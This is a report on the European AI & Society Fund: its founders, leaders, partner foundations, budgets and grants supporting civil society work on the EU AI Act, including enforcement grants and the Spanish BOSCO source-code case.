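# The European AI &amp; Society Fund: who leads it, who pays for it and what it funds

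## Who founded, finances and runs the Fund

The European AI & Society Fund is a philanthropic fund in Brussels. It collects money from foundations and gives it to civil society organisations in Europe that try to influence how governments and companies use artificial intelligence, including digital rights groups, trade unions, patients' associations and anti-racism networks. It started in September 2020 as the European AI Fund, with €1 million to give away and seven foundations backing it. By March 2026 it had 18 funding partners. Catherine Miller and Evelyne Paradis have been co-directors since Paradis joined in January 2026, and sources from before then may describe Miller as sole director.

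Much of the Fund's work concerns the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it has been in force since August 2024, with its duties taking effect in stages. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and puts obligations on the makers and users of systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, policing and welfare. In late 2025 the Commission presented the Digital Omnibus, which the Fund told other funders would rewrite parts of the AI Act and of the EU's data protection regulation.

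### How the pooled fund works

The European AI & Society Fund is a pooled fund, in which several foundations pay into one pot and a single team makes grants on their behalf. Each contributing foundation becomes a funding partner and sits on the Steering Committee, which includes all the partners and helps set the strategy. Partners can also join working groups. The Fund tells prospective partners that these groups' tasks include selecting new grantees.

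The Network of European Foundations, an association that runs joint programmes for its members and other donors, hosts the Fund. It supplies the legal, financial and administrative structure, according to the Fund's *About us* page. It also recruits staff. In one *Vacancy* notice, the Network sought a grants officer who would report both to the Fund and to Civitates, a larger fund for European democracy that it also hosts. The Fund's staff list of January 2026 had six people: the two directors, one person each for partnerships and fundraising, for grantmaking, and for communications and the grantee network, and the officer shared with Civitates.

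The Fund appeals to foundations because they can support work on AI in Europe without hiring their own specialists. Limelight Foundation, a Dutch funder of independent information, said when it joined in 2022 that the Fund had let it help include people whom AI harms directly, which it lacked the capacity to do alone. Other partners seem to value the education as much as the grantmaking. Eli Sugarman of the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large Californian donor, said in the Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* that taking part had helped Hewlett place Europe within its own emerging AI grants. The Fund and Ariadne, a network of donors, hold regular briefings for funders that are open to foundations that have not paid in.

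The Fund makes core grants and project grants. An organisation can spend a core grant as it chooses on its mission and its running costs, which are usually salaries. A project grant pays for a defined piece of work with its own goal and end date. The Fund's early grants fell somewhere between the two. The European AI Fund's *Annual Report August 2020* (2021) calls them "targeted core funding", meaning money to build up an organisation's general capacity, but specifically its capacity for policy work and advocacy. The Fund also does "field building", its term for training, meetings, research and introductions to other donors.

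### The founding

About a year before the launch, a group of funders met at Mozilla's office in Berlin to discuss how they might together shape the direction of AI in Europe. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, told the story in *Launching the European AI Fund*. The idea of a common fund took several more months, with dozens of organisations around the table. Seven foundations then put their names to it:

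- the Charles Stewart Mott Foundation, from the United States
- the King Baudouin Foundation, from Belgium
- Luminate, a funder in the philanthropic group of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar
- Mozilla
- Oak Foundation, from Switzerland
- Open Society Foundations, which George Soros founded
- Stiftung Mercator, from Germany

The founders argued for the Fund mainly on the grounds of timing. The Commission and national governments were going to spend the next five years planning Europe's digital transformation, and the founders feared that they would do so with input from the technology industry and hardly anyone else. In the launch announcement, idw's *New European AI Fund to shape the direction of AI in Europe*, the first co-chairs, Mark Surman of Mozilla and Swee Leng Harris of Luminate, said that civil society's voice "often gets lost" in debates over AI rules. They proposed giving consumer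 organisations, labour unions and groups for racial and economic justice some AI expertise of their own. According to the first annual report, deep technical knowledge of AI was scarce, and most of it was held within companies such as Amazon and Google.

This is why the Fund set out to involve organisations that had never worked on AI, provided that it was starting to affect the people they worked for, as well as to enlarge the handful of digital rights groups that already followed the subject. That choice has shaped the Fund ever since.

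The European AI Fund became the European AI & Society Fund in 2023, soon after its 2022 annual report appeared under the old name. In the renaming notice, the Fund said that the needs of people and society had been at the heart of its mission from the start. It may also have dropped the old name because it sounded like an investment fund, but this is a guess.

### The directors

Frederike Kaltheuner, the first director, was interim fund manager at the launch and became director at the start of 2021 (the first annual report gives both January and February). Kaltheuner mapped the field for an early round of grants on technology and Covid-19, asked each partner foundation what it wanted from the Fund and, with the programme manager, Alexandra Toth, wrote the first strategies for growth, communications and evaluation. Tech Policy Press's author profile, *Frederike Kaltheuner*, also lists posts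 as founding director of the technology and rights division at Human Rights Watch and as special adviser to a vice-president of the European Commission.

Catherine Miller took over in 2022, at the end of the Fund's trial phase. She had covered international news for the BBC, then been director of policy and later chief executive of Doteveryone, a British think tank on responsible technology. In May 2022 the Steering Committee agreed to renew its support for at least three more years, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Annual Report December 2021* (2023), which covers the year to December 2022. The committee hoped to raise its earlier commitments by at least a fifth and to recruit at least two more partners. Six joined in 2023 and 2024.

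The Fund also gives growth as its reason for having two directors. In the Fund's *Introducing our new Co-Director*, Miller said that co-leadership would allow it to "build on our achievements and scale and sustain the work". The Fund advertised the second post in 2025 and appointed Evelyne Paradis, who had spent 14 years as executive director of ILGA-Europe, the organisation for lesbian, gay, bisexual, trans and intersex people in Europe and Central Asia. Her background is in human rights and equality work, and the advertisement had said that candidates need not be technology experts. The two-director arrangement began at the same time as the 2026–2030 strategy.

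According to the job notice published by GFMD, a network for media development, the new Co-Director (Delivery) turns strategy into plans, oversees governance, leads financial planning with the Network of European Foundations, manages risk and looks after the team. The other post is Co-Director (Programmes), which by elimination is Miller's. Both share responsibility for the strategy itself and report to the Steering Committee. The *Vacancy* notice offered 0.6 to 0.8 of a full-time post, at a full-time equivalent salary of €92,000 to €105,000, alongside a director at 0.8. So the Fund has the equivalent of about one and a half full-time directors, and "co-leadership" is partly a way of adding management hours to an organisation that had outgrown one part-time head.

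The division may be less neat in practice. In January 2026, the *Our team* page listed both simply as co-directors and described Miller as leading the team and looking after strategic direction.

The directors answer to a committee of donors, co-chaired by two of its members. The first co-chairs were Surman and Harris. Becky Hogge of Open Society Foundations was a co-chair until May 2022, and that October the partners elected Carla Hustedt, who directs the Centre for Digital Society at Stiftung Mercator, as co-chair alongside Surman. In January 2026 the co-chairs were Hustedt and Guillermo Beltrà, policy director at Luminate Strategic Initiatives. The Network of European Foundations' March update, *State of Play* (2026), also listed Luminate and Stiftung Mercator as the co-chairing foundations.

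### The partners

All seven founders were still partners in March 2026. The others arrived in small groups.

| Joined | Funding partners | Number of partners by then |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Charles Stewart Mott Foundation, King Baudouin Foundation, Luminate, Mozilla Foundation, Oak Foundation, Open Society Foundations, Stiftung Mercator | 7 |
| By August 2021 | Ford Foundation, Robert Bosch Foundation, Fondation Nicolas Puech (since left) | 10 |
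| By December 2022 | Limelight Foundation, Porticus, Bertelsmann Stiftung (since left) | 13 |
| 2023 and 2024 | Adessium Foundation, AI Collaborative, Fondation de France, Fondazione Compagnia di San Paolo, John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, William and Flora Hewlett Foundation | 17 |
| By March 2026 | Postcode Loterij | 18 |

The Fund names its two former partners as Bertelsmann Stiftung and the Isocrates Foundation (formerly Fondation Nicolas Puech). The "20 foundations" in its recent publicity include every foundation that has ever paid in, 18 current partners and these two, so the figure is not the current size of the Steering Committee.

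The Fund has announced the size of two contributions. Luminate gave $1 million in 2024, according to *Luminate provides $1 million to grow our work*. When the Postcode Loterij, the Dutch postcode lottery, joined, the Fund announced that the lottery had given €1 million to support the new strategy.

Both gifts belonged to a fundraising drive that began in mid-2024. In its *Mid-term Strategy Update* (2024), the Fund committed to bringing "an additional €10m into the field" within 18 months from existing and new funders, chiefly to pay for four new grant programmes. More than €5 million came in during 2024, along with four new partners, according to *Our impact in 2024*. The Network of European Foundations recorded in March 2026 that the Postcode Loterij's million had completed the sum. The Fund's own headline says that partners "pledge" the €10 million, and a pledge can cover several years,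 so some of the money may not have been received by then.

That may be why the Fund's budget is shrinking despite a record fundraising result. The Network of European Foundations' *State of Play* (2025) gave the Fund's 2025 budget as €4.5 million. The 2026 budget is €3.5 million, more than a fifth lower. Neither update gives a reason for the cut. For comparison, Civitates has a 2026 budget of about €6 million.

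### Totals that do not match

The Fund has published two different totals for the money it has given away since 2020. In January 2026 its *About Us* page listed "over €14.5 million", for 70 organisations and 14 individual fellows in 26 countries. By March the Network of European Foundations was reporting over €13.6 million in 27 countries, and in September the Fund's *About Us* page also listed €13.6 million. The total therefore fell by about €900,000 while the number of countries rose. A cumulative total should fall only if someone has corrected a mistake, changed the definition of a grant or taken money back, and neither organisation explains the drop in these publications. The lower figure is safer to use because it is more recent and the Fund has kept to it.

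According to the Network's March 2026 update, the partners have contributed "over €10.5 million" since 2020, and the Fund has distributed over €13.6 million. It would be odd for a fund without other large income to give out €3 million more than it took in. The €10.5 million figure is probably out of date, because the same sentence appears word for word in the November 2025 update, which was published before the lottery's million arrived.

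Earlier figures also suggest a total above €10.5 million. The partners had committed over €7.5 million by late 2023, according to a *Vacancy* notice for a fundraiser, and the Fund secured more than €5 million more in 2024, bringing the total to more than €12.5 million by the end of that year. One figure may count cash received and the others promises, in which case all could be right, but the Network does not say so. The €10.5 million figure is therefore a poor guide to how much the foundations have committed to the Fund.

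### How independent the money is

On its page *Our funding partners*, the Fund promises "independent funding from philanthropy" but does not define "independent". The word most naturally means independent of the technology companies whose power the Fund wants to challenge. Read strictly, the promise holds, because none of the 18 partners is a technology company. But several partners owe their wealth to technology, and at least two are backed by a business that still operates.

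Luminate and AI Collaborative count as two partners, but both belong to The Omidyar Group, so organisations backed by the same eBay fortune hold two of the 18 seats and one of the two co-chair positions. The Hewlett Foundation's endowment originally came from a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, but the foundation has long been separate from the company.

Mozilla and Bosch are harder cases because the businesses behind their foundations are still running. The Mozilla Foundation owns the company that makes Firefox, which has for many years earned most of its revenue from search agreements, mainly with Google. The Robert Bosch Foundation holds about 94 per cent of the capital of Bosch, the German engineering group, but a separate trust holds the voting rights. Bosch builds AI into cars and industrial equipment, so it has an interest in how Europe regulates them.

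None of this shows that a donor has ever improperly influenced a grant. The Fund has paid researchers to investigate how large American technology firms dominate the market for AI, which a body protecting Google's allies would be unlikely to do. Pooling the money also limits each donor's influence, since a foundation that disliked a grantee would have to persuade the other partners. And organisations working on AI policy have few sources of funding that are wholly free of industrial wealth; the Ford and Mott foundations' money, for example, came from cars.

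Representatives of the Fund's donors play a large part in choosing grantees, whereas in many foundations staff or an outside panel choose them. For the first open call, the selection committee consisted of donors. Five outside experts reviewed the full applications but did not attend the meeting where the final decisions were made. Both the experts and the committee regretted this, and the Fund said it would involve experts earlier. In 2022, five external experts again advised, representatives of the partners assessed the applications, and the Steering Committee approved the grants.

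The circle of people is also small. Beltrà led the global policy team at Access Now, a digital rights group among the Fund's first grantees, and worked at Open Society Foundations before moving to Luminate. Fanny Hidvégi, whom the Fund once interviewed as a grantee from Access Now, is now policy director at AI Collaborative. Moves like these give funders people who know the subject first-hand, but they also mean that some of those people are former colleagues of applicants.

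## Core grants while the AI Act was being written, 2021–2024

The Fund's first large grants mostly paid for staff. Employing someone who understood AI or EU lawmaking allowed an organisation to take part in debates that technology companies had largely dominated. The grants began in April 2021, the month the Commission proposed the AI Act, and much of the grantees' work soon focused on that law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each adopted a position on the proposal, and they agreed on a common text in December 2023.

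### Two open calls and a pandemic

In September 2020, the European AI Fund's *Open Call for Funding* offered up to €1 million in grants of €20,000 to €150,000, each lasting up to 18 months. The Fund told organisations that had never worked on technology that this would not count against them.

By the 1 November deadline, 220 organisations from 28 countries had submitted a short questionnaire. Frederike Kaltheuner and a representative of the donors made the first selection, and the committee of donors then invited 32 applicants to write a full proposal. Sixteen received grants, about 7 per cent of those who had applied. The partners raised the budget to €1.55 million because the work was urgent, according to the King Baudouin Foundation's *Strengthening the voice of civil society in debate on AI*. Of the 220 applications, 100 came from the United Kingdom, Belgium and Germany. In its first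 annual report, the European AI Fund concluded that an open call does not guarantee a diverse group of applicants.

The 16 grantees came from a range of fields. Several were digital rights groups, such as European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network, and Panoptykon, a Polish organisation that monitors surveillance. Others included PICUM, a network of organisations that support undocumented migrants, and the European Patients' Forum, which represents people with chronic diseases. Friends of the Earth Europe applied with two partners to study data and automated decisions in farming.

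The Fund later extended these grants to April 2023, adding €560,000. This brought the totals to €160,000 each for EDRi and PICUM, €120,000 for the Patients' Forum and just over €80,000 for Panoptykon, according to the grant list in the Fund's second annual report. The grants averaged about €66,000 a year, which might cover one experienced employee.

A second open call in 2022 drew 143 applications from 33 countries. The Fund again shortlisted 32 and gave 14 of them €1.9 million over two years. It had also paid a consultant to help nine smaller applicants write their proposals, and three of the nine won grants. In *What we've learned from the 2022 Open Call*, Miller (2022) wrote that many applicants assumed that AI was generally bad and that everyone agreed. Many did not say what they wanted to change, and "lots" did not explain why they needed the money. Few proposals dealt with racial discrimination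 or climate damage, although Miller counted these among the areas where AI could do most harm.

In a smaller, separate effort in 2021, the Fund paid six organisations, which it had invited to apply, to study how European governments were using technology against Covid-19. The two rounds of 2020–21 came to €1.86 million, so these six grants cost about €310,000. The researchers found that governments had introduced tools without adequate safeguards or evidence that they worked, and had kept some invasive ones for longer than the pandemic required. The Fund credited one grantee, the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, with moving the British government from enthusiasm for vaccine passports towards hesitancy. But the effect did not last. In December 2021 the government made Covid passes compulsory at nightclubs and large events in England.

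### What the new staff did

Some grantees used the money to hire staff. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group, had relied on volunteers for five years before a grant allowed it to hire its first full-time employee in 2023. The European Disability Forum, an umbrella body for disability organisations, gained a full-time AI policy officer. Its director, Catherine Naughton, told the European AI & Society Fund that the forum had previously depended on digital rights groups for guidance.

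Hiring problems could also delay a grantee's work. The European Network Against Racism (ENAR) won a grant that started in April 2021, but it began work only in September 2022, when it appointed an adviser. The original grant was due to end the following month, so without the extension ENAR would have achieved almost nothing with it.

The Fund hoped that bringing such different organisations together would itself be useful, and there is some evidence that it was. In the Fund's *Impact report* (2023), Health Action International, which campaigns on access to medicines, recalled learning from other grantees how important the AI Act was. It found that few other health groups were working on the Act and built an advocacy programme around it.

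Another example is emotion recognition, software that is supposed to infer people's feelings from their faces or voices. Technology companies argued that it would help autistic people. Access Now and EDRi asked the European Disability Forum and the European Council of Autistic People whether this was true. Both doubted that the technology was needed or would work, and the civil society coalition on the AI Act used the autistic council's input in its position. A digital rights group alone could hardly have made that argument with the same authority.

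Friends of the Earth Europe drew more than 150 people to an online event about the technology that small food producers want, but it struggled to find common projects with the other grantees. Some smaller organisations found the Fund's own events a burden.

### What they asked for and what the law contains

EDRi and Access Now coordinated the coalition. In November 2021 it issued a joint statement, signed by 123 organisations, calling for an AI Act based on fundamental rights. The coalition wanted outright bans on the most harmful uses of AI and stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, which the Act allows if their makers and users meet requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight.

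Parliament accepted many of these demands in June 2023, and the European AI & Society Fund listed them as grantees' achievements. Several were narrowed or dropped in the negotiations with governments that followed.

| Subject | Parliament's position, June 2023 | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition and other biometric identification in public | Ban | Ban on police use, with exceptions for finding victims and missing people, preventing serious threats and locating suspects in serious crimes |
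| Biometric identification from recorded footage | Ban on most uses | Police may use it, normally with authorisation from a court or an administrative authority |
| Emotion recognition | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education only, with medical and safety exceptions |
| Predictive policing | Ban | Ban only on predictions about a person that rest solely on profiling or personality traits |
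| Migration | Border surveillance and forecasting tools added to the high-risk list | Forecasting tools left off the list; several border and asylum tools on it |
| Human rights impact assessments | Duty for organisations that use high-risk systems | Duty for public bodies, private providers of public services and users of some credit and insurance systems |
| Complaints | Right to complain about an AI system | Right to complain to a national supervisory authority |

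The losses were mostly in areas where police and border authorities had an interest. The clearest example is the ban on emotion recognition, which survived for employers and schools but not for police or border guards. Grantees had told the Fund that law enforcement and security bodies were lobbying for exemptions, and that the Council was opaque and hard for civil society to reach. Grantees had most influence in Parliament, but the provisions they won there were still open to negotiation.

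Migration was the hardest case. EDRi, PICUM, Access Now and the Refugee Law Lab, a Canadian research group, coordinated the ProtectNotSurveil campaign, in which 200 organisations and academics called on the EU to protect migrants in the Act. They pressed for a longer high-risk list, and legislators added systems that detect, recognise or identify people in migration and border control, except for checks of travel documents. Tools that help officials assess asylum applications had been on the list since the Commission's proposal. The campaigners did not get a ban on using discriminatory AI against people on the move. The final Act also puts police and migration authorities' entries in a non-public section of the EU register of high-risk systems, and gives the EU's large migration databases until the end of 2030 to comply.

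The European Disability Forum had more success with a more modest request, which was for AI law to include accessibility requirements and protection from discrimination. The final Act requires makers of high-risk systems to comply with EU accessibility law, but it has no general accessibility duty for lower-risk systems. Panoptykon wanted people to be able to complain about an AI system, and the final text allows that.

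When the Fund renewed EDRi's grant in 2024, EDRi planned to make the most of the Act's "small wins" while contesting its "harms and mistakes", according to the Fund's *Announcing €2m further grantmaking to support work on AI & Society* (2024). The Fund was a little more positive in *How ready are social and tech justice organisations*, calling the bans significant victories but acknowledging that the law falls short in many respects, for instance by letting companies judge how risky their own products are.

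### How much credit the grants deserve

The European AI & Society Fund's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) claims that grantees "strengthened fundamental rights" in the Act. That is probably true, but it is much harder to show that the Fund's money was the reason.

Most of the evidence comes from grantees' reports to their funder, and some of it measures activity rather than results. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties reported that its recommendations appeared in more than 100 amendments in Parliament. Members tabled more than 3,000 amendments to the Act, so getting one tabled was not especially difficult. EDRi told the Fund that without the coalition "there wouldn't be any of the achievements", but EDRi was one of the coalition's two coordinators.

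Others were also pressing for the same changes. EDRi's Reclaim Your Face campaign against facial recognition began in 2020, before the first open-call grants. In June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities called for a ban on using AI to recognise people in public spaces by their faces and other features. General-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots, is another case where the credit is doubtful. The Fund's list of successes credits the Irish council with advocating rules for it, but ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and made the subject hard for legislators to ignore.

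Two-thirds of grantees also received funding from at least one of the Fund's own partner foundations, and grantees named 41 philanthropic funders in all, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023). With several funders, it is hard to trace what each one's money paid for. Core grants make this harder because they go into an organisation's general budget alongside everyone else's contributions, so a foundation that gives them has to accept that it will rarely know exactly what it funded.

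The claim is stronger where a new employee did work that nobody else was doing. The Irish council used its grant to hire a technology fellow and found technical errors in the Commission's draft request for AI standards, the detailed specifications that companies can follow to comply with the Act. The Commission corrected them. According to the European AI & Society Fund, no other organisation had spotted the errors, which could have led to standards with the wrong measures of performance. The European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance had no experience of digital policy before its grant. It reported that it helped block proposals for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, that would have forced sex workers to disclose sensitive information. These accounts are also self-reported, but they at least link specific grants to specific changes.

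The Fund was one of many contributors to the AI Act's major bans. Its grants probably changed who took part in the negotiations more than they changed the final text.

### Long laws and short grants

The European AI Fund's first grants lasted 12 to 18 months, while the AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. An 18-month grant that started in April 2021 would have run out eight months before Parliament voted. In its first annual report, the Fund acknowledged that such short grants made it hard for organisations to attract and keep qualified staff, and that the main EU laws would take longer than 18 months to finish.

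*How to fund public interest work around AI in Europe?*, a study the Fund commissioned in 2021, also recommended long-term support over short interventions, because lobbying campaigns and policy debates often outlast the resources of civil society groups. It also found a good deal of duplicated effort. Interviewees most often wanted more investigations and more strategic litigation, meaning court cases chosen to set a precedent. By the study's count, the Fund had supported neither kind of expertise in its first two rounds. It added both in 2022.

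Two years later, the Fund's review of who was paying for the field found it still small and "financially precarious". Many grantees expected to cut back their AI work sharply or stop it without further funding. Some could offer staff only short contracts. Health and migration groups tended to be more financially secure than digital rights groups, but the Fund warned that they might not keep working on AI once a grant ended. Grantees relied heavily for core funding on Open Society Foundations, the Robert Bosch Foundation and Luminate. All three were also partners in the Fund, so if one changed strategy, an organisation could lose money both directly and through the Fund. The survey was voluntary and the answers were hard to compare, so the results are more useful for understanding the problem than for estimating its size.

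Grantees most wanted core funding over several years, and the European AI & Society Fund agrees. In *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026), it argued that unrestricted grants allow groups to work together and to change plans when politics changes, and that many of its grantees' successes in 2025 had taken years of continuous work. That seems right for lawmaking, because nobody can predict which clause will be at risk next year.

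The Fund also offers grants of up to €5,000 for learning and development, which now cover wellbeing too. Four grantees used them in 2022, and 29 applied in 2025, when about one in five requests concerned wellbeing at work. The Fund sees this as a sign of strain among activists, although it had many more grantees by then.

### Who was renewed and who was not

The European AI & Society Fund has never had enough money to support everyone it would like to. In June 2023 it opened a €200,000 programme of small Ecosystem grants. It received 159 applications, chose seven and closed the programme until the following year because the money had run out. Fewer than one in twenty applicants succeeded, a lower rate than in either of the large open calls.

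From 2024 the Fund gave much of its sustained support through the Build Initiative, which renews flexible grants to existing grantees. That year it could afford to keep only about two-thirds of its policy and advocacy grantees. According to its own account, *What we learned from our renewals process*, the Fund gave the most weight to an organisation's likely impact on AI in Europe and to whether it played a strategic or unique role, somewhat less to past impact and cooperation with others, and the least to financial need. It then adjusted the selection to keep a mix of expertise and countries, and to favour groups that its partner foundations were unlikely to fund directly.

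The Fund invited grantees to ask for increases of up to 30 per cent. Almost all asked for the maximum, but the Fund gave 15 per cent. "If there's money available, people ask for it", it said afterwards. It renewed grants to 21 organisations until December 2025. Eighteen shared €1.89 million under the Build Initiative, and three received €370,000 for work on enforcing the law.

In the next round, the Fund renewed support for 14 of the 24 grantees that submitted proposals in 2025 and ended it for the other ten, according to its *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations*. In the announcement, the Fund says it chose by assessing the proposals, but it gives no reasons for individual refusals. The €1.8 million runs to the end of 2027, an average of about €64,000 a year for each organisation, which is slightly less than the first grantees received even before inflation. EDRi's share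 fell from €160,000 in the previous round to €120,000, while the European Disability Forum's rose from €124,500 to €160,000.

Only eight of the 14 are eligible for unrestricted funding, so the Fund does not yet fully practise the flexibility it recommends to others. It plans to keep the ten departing organisations involved in its training and meetings as alumni.

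## Grants to enforce the law and challenge harmful uses of AI

In June 2024, weeks after EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval, the Fund changed the purpose of most of its new funding. It had mainly paid organisations to influence laws, but now it also wanted them to use laws by filing complaints, demanding documents, investigating companies and going to court. Miller wrote in *Making Regulation Work* that the Fund did not want "another paper tiger, like the GDPR", the EU's data protection regulation, which in her view people flagrantly breach. She also admitted that nobody yet knew which of the new legal tools would work best, so the grants were partly an experiment.

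### The Breakthrough Initiative

The Fund called the new grants the Breakthrough Initiative. Its *Strategy 2023-2025* (2024) set out four programmes with a combined budget of €10 million, and the Fund intended to start each one as money came in. By January 2026 it had announced awards under two of them, according to its earlier announcements and its page *Four programmes to shape AI*.

| Programme | Purpose | Planned budget | Awards announced by January 2026 |
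|---|---|---|---|
| Making Regulation Work | Enforce and test European law | €4 million | €2.77 million |
| Establishing Global Governance | Represent the public interest in international talks on AI | €2 million | None |
| New Political Thinking | Develop new policy ideas, starting with research on market power | €3 million | €450,000 |
| Writing New Narratives | Change how people talk about AI | €1 million | None |

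The announced awards total about €3.2 million, less than a third of the planned amount, even though the plan's period ended in December 2025. Spending on research and events would add to that total.

The global governance programme seems never to have started. The European AI & Society Fund's list of its publications, which runs to July 2026, includes no call for proposals or grants for it. The Fund did pay for a little of the same work through Making Regulation Work, from which the Irish Council for Civil Liberties received €171,106 in 2024. That grant was mainly to help enforce the AI Act but partly to work with the United Nations and other global forums.

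### Preparing for enforcement

Before it opened any calls, the Fund commissioned a report from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a group that works on the legal rights of civil society. *Strategic actions for philanthropy and civil society* mainly argues that officials would settle much of the Act's practical meaning in the two years after its adoption. They still had to decide how broadly to apply the bans and the exemptions for national security and migration, and what the makers of products like ChatGPT must do about risks to society. If civil society stayed away, industry could use those two years to widen the loopholes. The Fund wanted the report to direct money to advocacy, litigation, evidence, monitoring, campaigning and coalitions. Civil society groups do little else, so the advice on timing was probably more useful than the advice on what to fund.

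The first three Making Regulation Work grants went to existing grantees in 2024: the Irish council; Foxglove, a British group that takes legal action against technology companies and governments; and Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German organisation that brings strategic lawsuits. In January 2026 the Fund gave all three further funding as Build grants, so the two initiatives are not sharply separated.

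In February 2025 the European AI & Society Fund awarded ten AI Act implementation grants from 61 applications. The grants totalled €400,000, with a maximum of €60,000 each. Several of those described in the Fund's *New grantees start work to put social justice at the heart* paid for coalitions in single countries, because national governments must choose the authorities that supervise the Act. Homo Digitalis received €48,000 to build a Greek network. Hermes Center and The Good Lobby Italy received €60,000 to strengthen an Italian one, which now agrees on joint research and policy priorities.

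ECNL shared one of the largest grants, €60,000, with the Danish Institute for Human Rights. They wanted to influence the Commission's template for the fundamental rights impact assessments that the Act requires from some users of high-risk systems. The Fund considered this part of the Act weak and easy to reduce to a formality. A good template could make the assessments more effective.

The Fund also listed technical standards among the purposes of the implementation grants, but it supported standards work most clearly through Build. This work is slow and technical, and few charities can staff it. In 2024 the Fund gave €105,120 to ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, partly to keep an AI expert on the joint committee that writes the standards for the Act. The European AI & Society Fund's *Announcing €2m further grantmaking to support work on AI & Society* (2024)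 describes the aim as counterbalancing large technology companies from outside Europe. ANEC received another €118,800 in January 2026, according to the Fund's *Grantee Database*.

### The accountability grants

The largest part of the programme was a €2 million call for projects that would hold governments, employers and companies to account for harm done with AI. The European AI & Society Fund's *AI Accountability Grants* offered between €10,000 and €200,000 for work that had to finish by December 2026. Applicants did not need to be technology experts. The Fund would not pay for work on "hypothetical future risks of Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI with broadly human abilities. This restricted the money to harms that people can already take to a court or regulator, but it also excluded work to prepare for more capable systems.

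The call drew 325 proposals, a record for the Fund, and 15 of them (4.6 per cent) won grants. The published amounts total slightly more than the advertised €2 million, an average of about €138,000 per grant. Applicants had asked for €46 million, or roughly €142,000 each, so the Fund seems to have preferred funding a few projects almost in full to funding many in part.

Three-quarters of the rejected proposals came from social justice organisations rather than technology groups, which suggests that the Fund's early decision to involve newcomers had spread some interest in AI. But the European AI & Society Fund's analysis found that only 44 per cent mentioned any legal framework. Although the call was about accountability, most proposed softer measures, such as ethics frameworks or raising awareness. Applicants were much better at describing abuses by governments than harm from companies' systems,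 and just 7 per cent dealt with the dominance of large technology firms. The Fund could not tell whether the laws were too new or the applicants lacked legal and technical expertise.

The European AI & Society Fund's *15 new grantees to hold governments, employers and tech companies accountable* covers projects on subjects ranging from police facial recognition in Italy to data centres in West Dublin. AI Forensics, which investigates the algorithms of large platforms, received €160,000 to test a right of access to platform data under the Digital Services Act. The most striking result by any of the 15 grantees came in 2026, when AI Forensics showed that Grok, the chatbot and image generator of Elon Musk's company xAI, was producing large numbers of sexualised images of women and minors. Regulators acted on research into these images, and the scandal later helped to change the AI Act. Civitates'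 *Bridging the Tech Funding Gap* recounts the finding without connecting it to the accountability grant, so the Fund can claim to have supported the organisation but not necessarily the investigation.

Reversing.Works also has a strong record, though its best-known work came before the grant. In 2024 it revealed that Glovo, a food delivery company, was tracking couriers outside their shifts and keeping hidden scores on them. The Fund then gave it €80,000 to make this kind of technical help more accessible to unions, works councils and workers. A Spanish group, Observatorio de Trabajo, Algoritmo y Sociedad, received €132,757 to help informal Glovo couriers claim their rights under Spain's "Rider Law".

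The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin received €199,978, almost the maximum. The grant is for developing a way of auditing AI systems that combines computational methods, theories of justice and existing regulation, according to ADAPT's *AI Accountability Lab Awarded €199,978 Grant to Advance Justice-Oriented AI Auditing* (2025). A new method is harder to judge than an investigation because its value depends on whether auditors and regulators adopt it.

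The Fund and Civitates set aside up to €13,500 for about 20 days of research on whether civil society had the technical skills to question AI systems, under the terms of the Fund's *Strengthening technical expertise in civil society in Europe* (2025). The research found that too few organisations did. The Fund's *Closing the expertise gap* points out that the EU's technology laws rely on civil society to investigate products and gather evidence, and calls for the EU to pay for some of that work, partly from the fees and fines it collects under the Digital Services Act. The money would help, but groups funded partly by fines would have an interest in seeing more of them, and the companies would surely say so. The study also recommended that foundations pay for coalitions of technologists and campaigners, as some do in the United States.

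### The BOSCO case

The best-known court victory by one of the Fund's grantees concerns a Spanish program called BOSCO. Electricity suppliers use it to check who qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount for people on low incomes and some other groups, such as large families. The supplier enters the applicant's details, and BOSCO returns a result saying that the person meets the requirements, does not meet them or cannot be checked. It does not give reasons for a rejection.

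Civio, a Spanish non-profit newsroom, heard from people whom BOSCO seemed to have rejected wrongly. According to FSFE (2026), a European free-software organisation, Civio asked for the source code in 2018 to verify these accounts and look for other faults. The ministry did not reply, so Civio complained to Spain's transparency council. In February 2019 the council ordered the ministry to release the technical specification and the test results, but not the code, which it considered intellectual property.

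Civio went to court and lost twice. In December 2021 a central administrative court accepted the ministry's reasons for secrecy, and in April 2024 a higher court, the Audiencia Nacional, dismissed Civio's appeal and ordered it to pay costs. The judges relied on a report by a government IT official, who warned that an attacker could study the code, find a flaw that nobody else knew about and break into connected databases with information on people's taxes, disabilities or experience of domestic violence. The government's lawyer added that BOSCO was merely a tool, and that people could still challenge the resulting decision.

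The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case in November 2024 and ruled for Civio on 11 September 2025. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) rests on Spain's 2013 transparency law, which requires officials to weigh the harm from releasing information against the public interest in it. The judges held that a general claim that disclosure makes software less secure is not enough to justify withholding the code, since outside scrutiny can also make it more secure. The government had not described the risks well enough, and they concerned a narrow operation that its own lawyer had called auxiliary. The judges weighed those risks against the public interest in a program that automatically decided access to a social right without explaining its decisions, and whose errors would repeat across many applications. Civio needed the code itself because a description of how BOSCO was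 supposed to work could not show whether the code followed the law.

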